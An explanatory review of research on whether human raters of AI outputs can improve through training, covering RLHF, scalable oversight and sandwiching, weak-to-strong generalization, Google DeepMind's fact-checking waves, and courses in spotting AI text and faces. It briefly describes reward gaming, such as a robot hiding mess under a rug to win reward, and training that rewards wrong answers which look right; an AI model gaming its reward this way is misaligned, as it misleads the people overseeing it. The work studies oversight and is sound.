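# Can human evaluators be trained to keep pace with AI outputs?

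## What human evaluators do, and how real improvement would show

Human evaluators, also called raters, judge what AI systems produce, such as whether an answer is true, whether code does what its user asked, or whether an action is safe. Developers use these verdicts to train models and to oversee models already in use. The work gets harder as the systems get better, and most research on this problem has looked for ways to manage with evaluators' existing abilities. More scattered research, much of it from psychology, medicine and education, bears on whether evaluators can improve through practice, teaching or help from AI, and whether they can do so fast enough to keep pace with AI.

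### From a verdict to a trained model

Human judgments shape a model mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators rate a model's outputs or pick the better of two. Because people are slower and more expensive than computers, developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict the evaluators' judgments and score the far larger number of outputs that training requires. Training then pushes the main model towards outputs that score well. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) called RLHF very effective when evaluators can tell whether a model's behaviour is good or bad.

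Other judgments are narrower. A fact-checker takes one claim from a model's answer and decides whether the evidence supports it. A safety reviewer decides whether an output breaks a rule, or whether an action that an automatic filter has flagged is dangerous. In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, notes that people doing such reviews find it hard to keep looking closely for problems because nearly everything they see is fine.

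All this work has a common weakness. The model receives only the evaluator's verdict, and an evaluator gives the same verdict to a right answer and to a wrong one that looks right. Training then makes both more common. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. If its reward depends on whether the user seems happy on seeing the room, the robot gets as much reward for hiding the mess under the rug as for cleaning it up. It can do this without any intent to deceive. Irving and Askell (2019) wrote in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a system trained on human data might have "no notion of truth separate from what answers humans say ...".

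*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists three reasons evaluators miss errors: they lack time, attention or care; they cannot see all the relevant information; or the output is too hard to assess correctly even with full information and plenty of time. It adds that some knowledge workers now pass their tasks to a chatbot, which defeats the purpose of asking a human. Training does not give hurried evaluators more time, but it might make difficult outputs easier to assess.

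### The evaluator as a constant

Scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, is research on methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check alone. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues described the problem as a shortage of time. They imagined a user who could judge how well a robot had cleaned an office after inspecting it in detail for a few hours, but nobody has that much time for every training example. They therefore proposed ways to manage with few careful judgments: reveal the true reward on only a fraction of attempts, let the system request a judgment where it would learn most, and use easily observed proxies such as visible dirt on the floor. None of these methods changes the evaluator, and on this account none needs to, because the evaluator's considered judgment is the standard.

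Researchers soon shifted their focus from evaluators' limited time to their limited ability. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addressed tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. It proposed that two AI agents argue in short statements while a human decides which gave the more true and useful information. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that may outdo people at most of the skills a task requires.

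No system of that breadth existed in 2022, so researchers used a proposal by Ajeya Cotra, called sandwiching, to test oversight methods on existing models. Experimenters choose a task at which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts assess the answers only at the end. A method that works in this test might also work on systems whose answers no expert can assess.

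The design depends on participants remaining non-experts. A participant who already knew the subject, or learned it along the way, would reveal little about the oversight method. Bowman and colleagues therefore excluded two of their ten participants, who had done far better than the rest without the model.

Burns and colleagues took the person out altogether. In their experiments a small language model plays the evaluator. The researchers first train it on correct labels, then have it label new examples, mistakes included, and train a much larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally they train a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find the ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

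> PGR = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, PGR is 0.5. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when supervised by a model at roughly GPT-2's level, and nearly 80% when the researchers added a training term that favoured confident predictions. The student recovered much less when predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task closest to everyday evaluation.

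Burns and colleagues said they aimed to generalise beyond human supervision, not to improve it, and they counted it an advantage that their set-up needs no human participants. They also acknowledged that a weak model's mistakes may differ from a person's. Another limitation is that PGR treats the supervisor's score as a given. If a month of training raised an evaluator's score from 60% to 70%, PGR would use the new score as its baseline and would not measure the improvement. Later work still uses weak models in place of people. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) finds that their supervision is even weaker on unfamiliar data, and proposes a method that learns which of several weak models to trust.

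Holding human ability constant makes an experiment easier to interpret, and a small gain in human skill may not matter much if AI systems become far more capable than people. But none of these researchers claimed that people cannot learn, and experiments designed this way don't measure how much training could improve their skill.

Meanwhile, reviewers are short of time again. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite company reports that AI writes 75% or more of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They expect the volume of code to overwhelm human reviewers long before the code becomes too difficult for an expert to follow, and they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to that much output. They propose requiring staff to explain a piece of research to independent auditors without AI help, and stopping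 its development if the staff cannot. The threat of such an audit might make staff study harder, but the audit itself would not teach them anything.

### Can people learn to judge?

Irving and Askell, who worked on debate at OpenAI, saw that its success depends on the judge. Judges who drop a bias once a debater exposes it will reach better answers than they would alone, while those who like having the bias confirmed will reach worse ones. Irving and Askell guessed that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, but they admitted that this was only intuition and did not know whether people are above the threshold. If they guessed right, a modest gain in skill could matter a great deal for judges just below it.

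Their list of research questions includes "Can we train people to be better judges?" The candidate methods were peer review, practice, exercises against bias, argument mapping (drawing out the structure of an argument), expert panels and tournaments. They were encouraged by research on forecasting, where some amateurs had proved unusually good and brief training had helped others, and they hoped to find, train or assemble "superjudges". They also asked whether judging ability carries over from one domain to another, which matters because researchers can score judges only on questions with known answers, and the judges' real work is on questions nobody can yet answer.

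In one of Irving and Askell's informal trials, two people debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, and one of them was lying. The layperson believed the liar because of a misunderstanding of the question that the honest debater never noticed. In a second debate, on a different question, judges could ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest side. Two debates prove very little, but the improvement came from a new rule, and someone who saw only the verdicts might have thought the judges had become more skilled.

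AISI builds its agenda on this earlier list but shifts the emphasis to how to align a model when the raters have limited attention, biases and gaps in knowledge. It treats this as a problem of mechanism design, which means arranging the rules so that imperfect participants produce a good result. Its eight sub-questions cover weighting verdicts by confidence, pooling raters, letting them discuss, giving them time to reflect, judging trustworthiness from tone, letting raters question the model, giving them weaker AI assistants, and having one copy of a model find flaws in another's argument. The question closest to training is whether people can learn how long to spend on each decision. AISI also calls for trials of oversight protocols with human participants, including a new test of cross-examination, a rule meant to stop debaters from winning through ambiguous language.

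### Four ways to raise a score

A team of evaluators may score higher than it did last year because its manager picked better people, trained the same people, gave them a tool, or combined several people's verdicts. Of these, only training changes the evaluators themselves. To score evaluators, researchers need a reference answer, which is the verdict they treat as correct. Unaided accuracy is the share of items a person judges correctly without AI help, and assisted accuracy is the share they judge correctly with AI help available.

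The sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues contains all four. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which range from school to professional level. Another group took QuALITY, a reading test with stories of about 5,000 words, and had five minutes for each question. Participants answered 100 questions with an AI assistant and another 100 without it.

| Arrangement | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
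|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four participants alone, combined vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participant with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four participants with model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Excluded top scorer, alone | 84% | 89% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Selecting the strongest evaluators produced the highest scores. The two people the researchers set aside scored higher alone than the others did with the model and a vote combined. But there was only one such person per task, and the researchers identified them after seeing the scores, so luck may have inflated the results. Bowman and colleagues also could not fully rule out cheating, though they thought an unusual talent for trivia and speed-reading was more likely.

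The tool raised accuracy by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY, but it raised confidence even more. On MMLU, participants' average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, so people who had slightly underrated themselves now overrated themselves. Their calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right, got worse. Average accuracy can also hide a failure to supervise. If an AI is right on 90% of items, an evaluator who always agrees with it scores 90% but catches none of its errors. A study of oversight therefore also needs to measure the error-catching rate, which is the share of the AI's wrong answers on which the human gives the right verdict. Over-reliance means accepting the AI's advice when one would have judged better without it.

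Combining verdicts raised accuracy by almost nine points on MMLU without the model, but by barely more than one on QuALITY, probably because nobody could read the whole story in five minutes and voting can't make up for passages that no voter has read. Irving and Askell had pointed to the mathematics behind combining verdicts, Condorcet's jury theorem. If three judges err independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time.

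As for training, participants saw the correct answer after every question. Their accuracy rose by an average of 0.7% between the first and second halves of their work with the model, and three of the eight did not improve at all. They did learn some things about the assistant, such as to trust its facts more than its arithmetic. But this is weak evidence against training evaluators, because the questions ranged so widely that, as Bowman and colleagues expected, participants could learn almost nothing from one answer that would help with the next question.

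### When experience improves judgment

Psychologists have a fairly settled account of when practice helps. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgment goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters whose intuition was excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. Skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer valid cues, and adequate opportunity to learn those cues through practice and usable feedback. Firefighters can learn the signs that a burning building is about to collapse, but even years of experience don't let traders predict a share price's next move from public information, because other traders would already have acted on any sign of it.

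In some environments, people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for these environments and give the example of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them and made the hunches come true. Skill is also narrower than professionals suppose. For example, auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be poor at spotting fraud. People also cannot tell which of their own intuitions rest on skill, so their confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is reliable.

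By these standards, conditions vary widely among AI evaluators. A rater who marks arithmetic against an answer key has regular problems and instant feedback, while one who compares two legal arguments may never find out which was sounder. If the employer scores raters on agreement with their colleagues, they get quick feedback but may learn to repeat their colleagues' mistakes. Evaluators also face a problem that firefighters do not, because RLHF pushes a model towards whatever evaluators reward. The errors they can spot should become rarer while the ones they miss survive, so cues that a rater learned on one model may be useless on the next.

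The same article describes a more hopeful case. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers questioned them closely about particular incidents and identified the cues they used, some of which were new to the medical literature. The researchers then built a course to teach these cues to new nurses. So expertise that took years to form can sometimes be turned into teaching material.

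Even when practice works, a trainer cannot reliably tell by watching people practise. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define performance as the temporary fluctuations in behaviour or knowledge measurable during or just after practice, and learning as the relatively permanent change that supports later recall and use in new situations. Either can change without the other. In a classic experiment, rats wandered through a maze for ten days without reward and seemed to learn little. When food appeared on the eleventh day, their errors dropped at once to about the level of rats that had found food all along. Performance can also improve without lasting learning. Cramming usually raises scores in the short run, but people usually retain more when the same practice is spaced out, as a study of postal workers learning to type new postcodes found. Learners tend to take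 a smooth session as proof of progress, so they may prefer the worse method.

AI help can easily make practice sessions go smoothly. But an evaluator who hands part of the thinking to a tool, which psychologists call cognitive offloading, can score well at the time and learn little. Only a later test, on new items and without AI help, shows whether the evaluator can apply what they learned during practice, which is called transfer.

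### Two measures of what practice leaves behind

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, turned that requirement into two quantities for people who check claims with AI. Let Y be 1 when a person judges a claim correctly and 0 otherwise, and let E be the average over people and claims. The Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) compares two ways of practising, c and k, by a later test:

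> ETE(c, k) = E[Y later, after practice c − Y later, after practice k]

A positive ETE means that c left people better at the task than k did, and a negative ETE means that it left them worse. The later test uses new claims and no AI. Both groups must be tested on the same kind of claims, after the same delay and with the same other sources allowed, and people must be randomly assigned to a way of practising.

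The Tool-Removal Cost (TRC) keeps the practice the same and changes only what is available at the moment of judging:

> TRC(c) = E[Y now, with the tool − Y now, without the tool]

A positive TRC means that the tool helps at that moment. The name is slightly misleading because, as Trattner stresses, TRC doesn't measure lost skill or dependence. To estimate it, researchers have to switch the tool on and off at random among people who have had the same practice.

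An invented example shows how scores with an AI tool can differ from lasting skill. One group practises checking claims with the tool and scores 85% while using it. A month later, without the tool, the group scores 66% on new claims. A second group, which practised alone, scores 76% on the same later test. ETE against active practice is 66 − 76 = −10 points.

It is tempting to conclude that the tool cost its users ten points of skill. But ETE compares two groups at one time, and deskilling, the loss of a skill one had because a tool now does the work, is a change in the same people over time. (Studies of endoscopists and programmers have made that worry concrete.) The same ETE fits quite different histories, depending on where both groups began:

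| Unaided accuracy before practice | Change in tool group | Change in group that practised alone | ETE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +6 points | +16 points | −10 points |
| 66% | none | +10 points | −10 points |
| 72% | −6 points | +4 points | −10 points |

Only the last row shows a fall, and that may be because the later claims were harder. Trattner warns that a before-and-after difference on two sets of claims means little unless the sets are known to be equally difficult. A third group that did no extra practice would help show whether the tool caused the fall. If that group also fell from 72% to 66%, the tool probably wasn't the cause. If it ended at 60%, practice with the tool would have an ETE of +6 points against doing nothing and −10 against practising alone. Those ten points still matter to an employer who needs people able to judge unaided, because they could have gained more skill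 by practising alone for the same month.

The drop from 85% to 66% is not a TRC of 19 points either, because a month separates the two scores, the claims differ, and people forget. Trattner faced a similar problem in real data from a study that assigned 552 American adults to check health claims with one of two AI interfaces or with sources alone. Right after practice, the people in the AI groups judged eight more claims, the first four with the tool and the last four without it. Among those whose interface showed the AI's answer first, accuracy fell from 88.6% with the tool to 69.2% without it. Because the assisted claims always came first, tiredness or further practice could account for part of the gap, so Trattner declines to call it a TRC.

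## Google DeepMind's fact-checkers: raters who improved with practice

Few experiments test evaluators on the same task more than once. A series of fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind did so as a by-product of studying how best to combine human and AI judgments. Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues published the work in October 2025 and later revised it. As they tried new forms of AI help, they needed new groups working without it for comparison. By the last round, the unaided raters had closed more than half of the original gap between themselves and the AI.

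In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the team had results, Bridgers (2024) said they chose fact-checking because people already find it hard and because its right answers depend less on taste than most judgments of quality do. Bridgers described the arrangement as a form of sandwiching, with the AI between ordinary raters and expert fact-checkers.

### The raters, the AI and the sentences

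The team took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence was that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Raters saw the whole answer, researched the sentence online and decided whether it was accurate. A sentence counted as inaccurate if it contained even one false claim. The reference answer for each sentence was the majority verdict of three people from a separate pool with special training in fact-checking.

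The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro the team had trained on worked examples by skilled human checkers. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence for and against each, extracted exact quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts and took the majority verdict from the rest. The AI's confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed with this verdict. For example, if 30 of 40 usable attempts ended in "accurate", the verdict was "accurate" with 75% confidence.

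The human raters came from Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. The team screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking, and gave them a short tutorial before their first one-hour session. For the first wave, the team recruited raters for 800 hours of work without AI help. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among the five or so people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time, and the AI was right 87.7%.

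### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

The AI was better overall, but the human majority did better on the sentences where the AI was least confident. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above a cut-off and used the human majority's verdict otherwise. With the cut-off at 62%, the human majority decided 280 sentences and scored 71.3% on them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The AI decided the other 1,638 and was right on about 92% of them.

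The combination scored 89.3%, 1.6 points more than the AI alone. The gain is small because people decided only 15% of the sentences, so even an 11-point advantage on those sentences adds little to the total. The team also chose the cut-off using the same sentences on which it reported the result, which tends to inflate the score.

Confidence-based routing has done worse in later studies. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Jain led with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, found a gain of only 0.4 points across eight sets of questions. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Routing works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. When Xu and colleagues tested deception detection, the AI's confidence separated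 right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

### How much of the AI's work to show

The team next asked whether AI help would make people better at judging the sentences the AI was unsure about. The danger was that people would follow the AI's verdicts, which on these sentences were worse than their own. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, describes the risk that raters who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation will always defer to it.

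In a second wave, the researchers compared ten groups. One worked without the AI. Eight saw different parts of the AI's output: its search results, the quotations it selected as evidence, its reasoning, verdicts, confidence, or some combination of these. The last group saw two AI reports that argued for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate. In the instructions, the researchers warned every assisted group that the AI could be wrong.

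| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing AI reports | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

These are individual scores, and the last column is the error-catching rate. (The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.) Selected evidence raised accuracy when the AI was right and did not detectably lower it when the AI was wrong. It was the only form of help that produced a statistically significant overall gain. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts over-relied on them. They did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong, so their average accuracy barely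 changed. Verdicts with a confidence score also led to over-reliance, but verdicts alone did not lead to a statistically significant amount of it.

Evidence may be safer because a rater can read the quotation and disagree when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. However, raters spent longer on each sentence with every kind of help, and much longer with evidence than without it.

### When evidence stopped helping

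The second wave had too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so the team reran the evidence condition and opened it to everyone who had taken part before. Routing the uncertain sentences to these raters gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for unaided raters. Those unaided verdicts came from the first wave, when the raters were newer to the task, but Jain and colleagues present the difference as a benefit of assistance.

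In a third wave, the team removed the mismatch by running an unaided group and three assisted groups under the same conditions, over all 1,918 sentences. It again recruited raters from the whole pool.

| | Earlier wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided individuals, all sentences | 75.1% (first) | 82.7% |
| Unaided individuals, 280 uncertain sentences | 67.3% (second) | 74.1% |
| AI with uncertain sentences routed to unaided majority | 89.3% (first) | 90.3% |
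| AI alone | 87.7% | 87.7% |

The gap between the average unaided rater and the AI had shrunk from 12.6 points to 5.0. On the uncertain sentences, unaided raters now did about as well as second-wave raters had done with evidence.

Evidence no longer gave the raters a detectable advantage. The routed system scored 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without it. The fullest assistance, which showed everything from search results to confidence scores, lowered accuracy on the uncertain sentences to 70.0%, compared with 74.1% without it.

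The better raters are on their own, the more accuracy they lose by deferring to the AI. The AI was right on 60.5% of the uncertain sentences in every wave. A second-wave rater who copied its verdicts would have scored about 7 points lower than when working alone, and a third-wave rater nearly 14 points lower. Giving raters evidence carries less of this risk, but those who have become good at finding sources may not need it. Jain and colleagues conclude that assistance which works for one group of raters may not work for another, or for the same group later. A developer who tests an assistant on beginners and then gives it to an experienced team could therefore be slowing the team down without improving its verdicts, or making them worse.

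The final labels also improved less than the individual raters did. Individuals gained 7.6 points across all the sentences, but the routed system gained only one, again because it used human verdicts on so few of them. The benefit to a purely human majority vote is uncertain too, because Jain and colleagues give two figures for its accuracy in the first wave, 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in an appendix. The third wave's figure is 85.8%. If the appendix is right, the vote improved by only 1.1 points, although it also had fewer raters per sentence (3.6 on average, down from 5.3). That would mean the third-wave raters made fewer of the scattered mistakes that voting already cancels out, but still made the mistakes that most raters share.

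### Did practice make them better?

Jain and colleagues compared the average performance of a pool of raters at different times, and they think the raters improved with experience. This is plausible, but the pool's average can rise without any rater learning.

A rater could have had up to seven one-hour sessions of practice before the third wave: two in the first wave, three in the second and two in the repeat of the evidence condition. Jain and colleagues add that raters may also have gained experience from other teams' fact-checking tasks. However, the published averages combine returning raters with newcomers, so they do not show how much any individual improved.

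They also don't show whether weaker raters dropped out. If half of the first-wave raters were right 67.5% of the time and the other half 82.7%, the average would be 75.1%. If only the better half came back, the average would rise to 82.7% without any rater improving. The real pool was surely not split so evenly, but people who find a task frustrating, or suspect that they are bad at it, have good reason not to sign up again.

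Greater effort is less likely to explain the improvement. In a side experiment, the team offered to double the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% of their verdicts right. Unaided accuracy on the uncertain sentences rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be chance. Raters in the third wave reached 74.1% on the same sentences.

Memory can't explain much either. All three waves used the same set of sentences, so a returning rater could have seen one again, perhaps after seeing the AI's verdict on it. But first-wave raters checked only about 13 sentences an hour, so at that pace seven sessions would cover about 90, or less than 5% of the set. The overlap could be larger for the sentences the AI was unsure about, since the second wave used them heavily, but even a very active rater would have seen perhaps one in ten of them before.

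It is not obvious how the raters learned, if they did. In Kahneman and Klein's account, people need usable feedback to develop skill, and the team describes immediate feedback only on a reading quiz in the tutorial, not on the ratings. Fact-checking may itself provide some feedback. A rater who believes a sentence and then finds a reliable source that contradicts it learns something about their first impressions, and perhaps about where to search, even if nobody reveals the reference answer.

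The raters may also have improved simply because they got used to the rules. Under the instructions, a claim counted as accurate if no reputable source contradicted it, and an opinion did if it was reasonable and widely held. People who misapply such rules at first can raise their scores quickly by learning to apply them correctly. An employer would welcome that improvement, but it might not carry over to a task with different rules.

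Other researchers have kept better track of who returned. In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), online workers judged statements about COVID-19 in four monthly rounds, with newcomers and returning workers analyzed separately. A later account, *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), reports that agreement rose when a round contained only returning workers, and interprets this as workers improving with experience. But these workers had judged the same statements before and had chosen to come back. They also spent longer on each statement than newcomers did, so they may have been more careful rather than more skilled.

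Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, avoided the problem of a changing pool by following the same 25 people as they labelled techniques of social influence in AI-written conversations. Each person labelled 30 conversations, then about 175 others, then the original 30 again. They became faster and more confident. The experts among them also noted more possible consequences of the influence, up from 2.3 to 3.3 per conversation, while the non-experts hardly changed. Agreement among the annotators barely increased, and because there were no reference answers, the study cannot show whether their judgments became more accurate.

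The Google DeepMind team had a large set of sentences with reference answers, which that study lacked. Adding a randomised training arm would let them measure learning directly. They could test new raters without AI, then randomly assign them to practise with corrections, practise without corrections, or do no extra practice. Some weeks later, everyone would judge new sentences, again without AI. Including raters who had abandoned the practice would keep drop-out from being mistaken for learning. The difference between any two groups would be an Epistemic Transfer Effect, and comparing the two practice groups would show how much feedback matters. The researchers could then give a random half of each group the AI's evidence for a further set of sentences, to test whether training makes evidence unnecessary, which the third wave only suggests.

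Jain and colleagues also propose an AI assistant designed to teach raters as well as help them with the sentence in front of them. They expect the balance between people and AI to keep shifting as models improve, but their comparison doesn't capture that shift. The AI scored 87.7% in every wave because the team kept using the same one, and the sentences came from a chatbot of early 2024. In real use, both would have changed. When Xu and colleagues gave a different set of factual questions to GPT-5-mini and to lay raters, the model scored 86.7% and the human majority 69.4%. Because the questions and the people were different, this result doesn't mean that the earlier raters had lost their progress. Still, raters who narrow the gap with one model through practice may not narrow it with the next model.

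## Short courses in spotting machine-made text and faces

Google DeepMind's fact-checkers seemed to improve with practice, but the changing pool of raters makes it hard to be sure. Cleaner tests exist for the narrower skill of telling whether a person or a machine made a text or a picture of a face. The experimenters always know the right answer, so they can correct learners at once and test them on as many new items as they like. They can also compare trained people with untrained ones. All the scores in these trials are for unaided judgments.

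### Learning from corrections

The first attempt to train people on text was discouraging. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked online workers whether a person or GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had written a series of stories, news articles and recipes. Untrained workers were right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. Other workers first received one of three short trainings:

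- Written advice on what to look for led to 52% accuracy.
- Three practice texts, with answers and explanations, led to 55%.
- Three pairs of texts, one human and one machine-made, with the same explanations, led to 53%.

Only the practice texts produced a statistically significant gain, and that gain was no longer significant when the researchers looked at stories, news or recipes separately. Each worker judged just five texts, which left little chance to learn during the task.

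Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, gave learners much more feedback and no advice. They showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages, each about 100 words long. Both passages in a pair continued the same text, one written by its human author and the other by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Participants chose the passage they thought was human and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly assigned some people to see the right answer after every pair, while the rest saw their results only at the end. The feedback group was right 65.1% of the time and the other group 55.4%.

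The feedback group also improved over time, with its odds of a right answer rising by about 5% with each trial, while the other group showed no trend. Participants judged each pair before seeing its answer, so they must have been applying something they had learned from earlier pairs. The experiment included no later test, so we don't know whether people kept the skill once the corrections ended, which is what Trattner's Epistemic Transfer Effect would measure.

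Participants tended to assume that the passage that was easier to read was the human one, but they found the machine's passage easier in about 70% of pairs. Feedback helped partly by weakening this assumption, though it did not remove it. A few people in the group without feedback were wrong far more often than chance would explain, apparently because they had noticed a real difference between the two kinds of text but mistaken which kind was human. Nobody in the feedback group did this, presumably because the corrections soon exposed the mistake.

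### Feedback and false confidence

People who got no feedback were least accurate when they were most confident, with less than half of their top-rated answers correct. The most confident answers in the feedback group were much more accurate. Average confidence was almost the same in both groups, at 4.2 with feedback and 4.3 without, so feedback changed which answers people felt sure about rather than simply making them less confident.

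Feedback only partly fixed people's misplaced confidence. When Milička and colleagues controlled for other influences on accuracy, people in the feedback group were no longer more confident when they were wrong, but their tendency to be more confident when they were right fell just short of statistical significance.

A little training can also make false confidence worse. When Clark and colleagues trained workers with three practice texts, the share of answers marked "definitely" human or machine rose from about 50% to 65%, while accuracy rose by only five points. Three corrected examples may make people feel trained without showing them where they go wrong. A company that briefs its evaluators with a few worked examples could have the same problem and would not notice unless it compared their confidence with their accuracy.

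### Experience or selection?

People who often use chatbots for writing may learn to spot AI text without a course. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, hired freelancers to judge whether English nonfiction articles were written by AI. Half of the 300 articles were. The majority vote of five people who often used chatbots for writing work was wrong on only one article. Four people without that experience judged the first 60 articles and labelled 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI, which is close to guessing. None of the nine had any training or feedback.

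The title credits frequent use, but the researchers had also selected the five experts for their high scores. They began with five freelancers, one of whom edited AI-written text every day and was nearly perfect. They then recruited ten more people with professional backgrounds in writing or editing who often used chatbots. These ten took a short test made of articles that most of the original five had got wrong, and five of them passed. Four of those five scored at least 90% on the full set of 60 articles and joined the original top scorer as the "experts".

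So six out of ten people with the right kind of experience did not meet the standard. Experience may still help, since four out of ten is a high rate for a task at which most people do little better than guess. But Russell and colleagues did not follow anyone over time, and perceptive readers may be more likely to find work editing AI text. One of the four poor detectors used chatbots daily, though not for writing. Milička and colleagues found no link between how often people used AI and how well they did, although they asked about all kinds of use.

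The experts' skill was no fluke, however. After the selection they judged 240 new articles, and their majority vote was wrong on one.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, also deliberately chose experts, to find the upper limit of human detection. Their 19 annotators, who all studied or worked with language models, averaged 87.6% accuracy across nine languages. But expertise helps only if the text contains noticeable signs of whether a person or a machine wrote it. The annotators were right almost every time on Chinese questions and answers, and close to 50% of the time on Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles.

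### A five-minute lesson on faces

Untrained people do even worse with faces than with text. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) found that people judged AI-generated white faces to be human more often than photographs of real people. Those who made the most errors were again the most confident.

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested a lesson that took about five minutes. It pointed out flaws in AI-generated faces, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. Learners then judged ten faces, with feedback after each, and saw the flaws again. The 664 participants included 283 super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. The fake faces came from StyleGAN3, an image generator released in 2021.

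In the first experiment, participants saw one face at a time and said whether it was real. Ordinary participants caught 31% of the fakes without the lesson and 51% with it. Super-recognisers caught 41% without it and 64% with it. Each score comes from a separate group, not from the same people before and after training. The trained super-recognisers had done slightly worse than the untrained ones on some earlier face tests, so it is unlikely that they were simply better to begin with.

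Catching more fakes is not necessarily a sign of skill, because anyone who calls every face fake will catch them all. Gray and colleagues therefore used signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well a person tells the two kinds of face apart) from response bias (a general leaning towards one answer). Let H be the share of fake faces that a person calls fake, and F the share of real faces that the person wrongly calls fake. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero:

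> sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
>
> response bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell real faces from fake ones, and a negative d′ means they call real faces fake more often than they do fake faces. A positive c means they lean towards answering "real".

In a second experiment, new participants saw a real and a fake face side by side and were asked to pick the fake. A tendency to answer "real" or "fake" cannot affect their scores, because every pair contains one of each.

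| Group | Fakes caught | d′ | c | Right choice from a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no lesson | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 | 42% |
| Ordinary, after lesson | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 | 48% |
| Super-recognisers, no lesson | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 | 54% |
| Super-recognisers, after lesson | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 | 64% |

The lesson made people better at telling real faces from fake ones, but also readier to call any face fake. The group averages allow a rough estimate of how much each effect mattered. Super-recognisers wrongly rejected about 37% of real faces with or without the lesson, so nearly all of their improvement came from greater skill. For ordinary participants, the figure seems to have risen from about 46% to 51%, so some of their 20-point gain came from saying "fake" more often. When participants judged pairs of faces, the gains shrank to 6 points for ordinary participants and 10 for super-recognisers.

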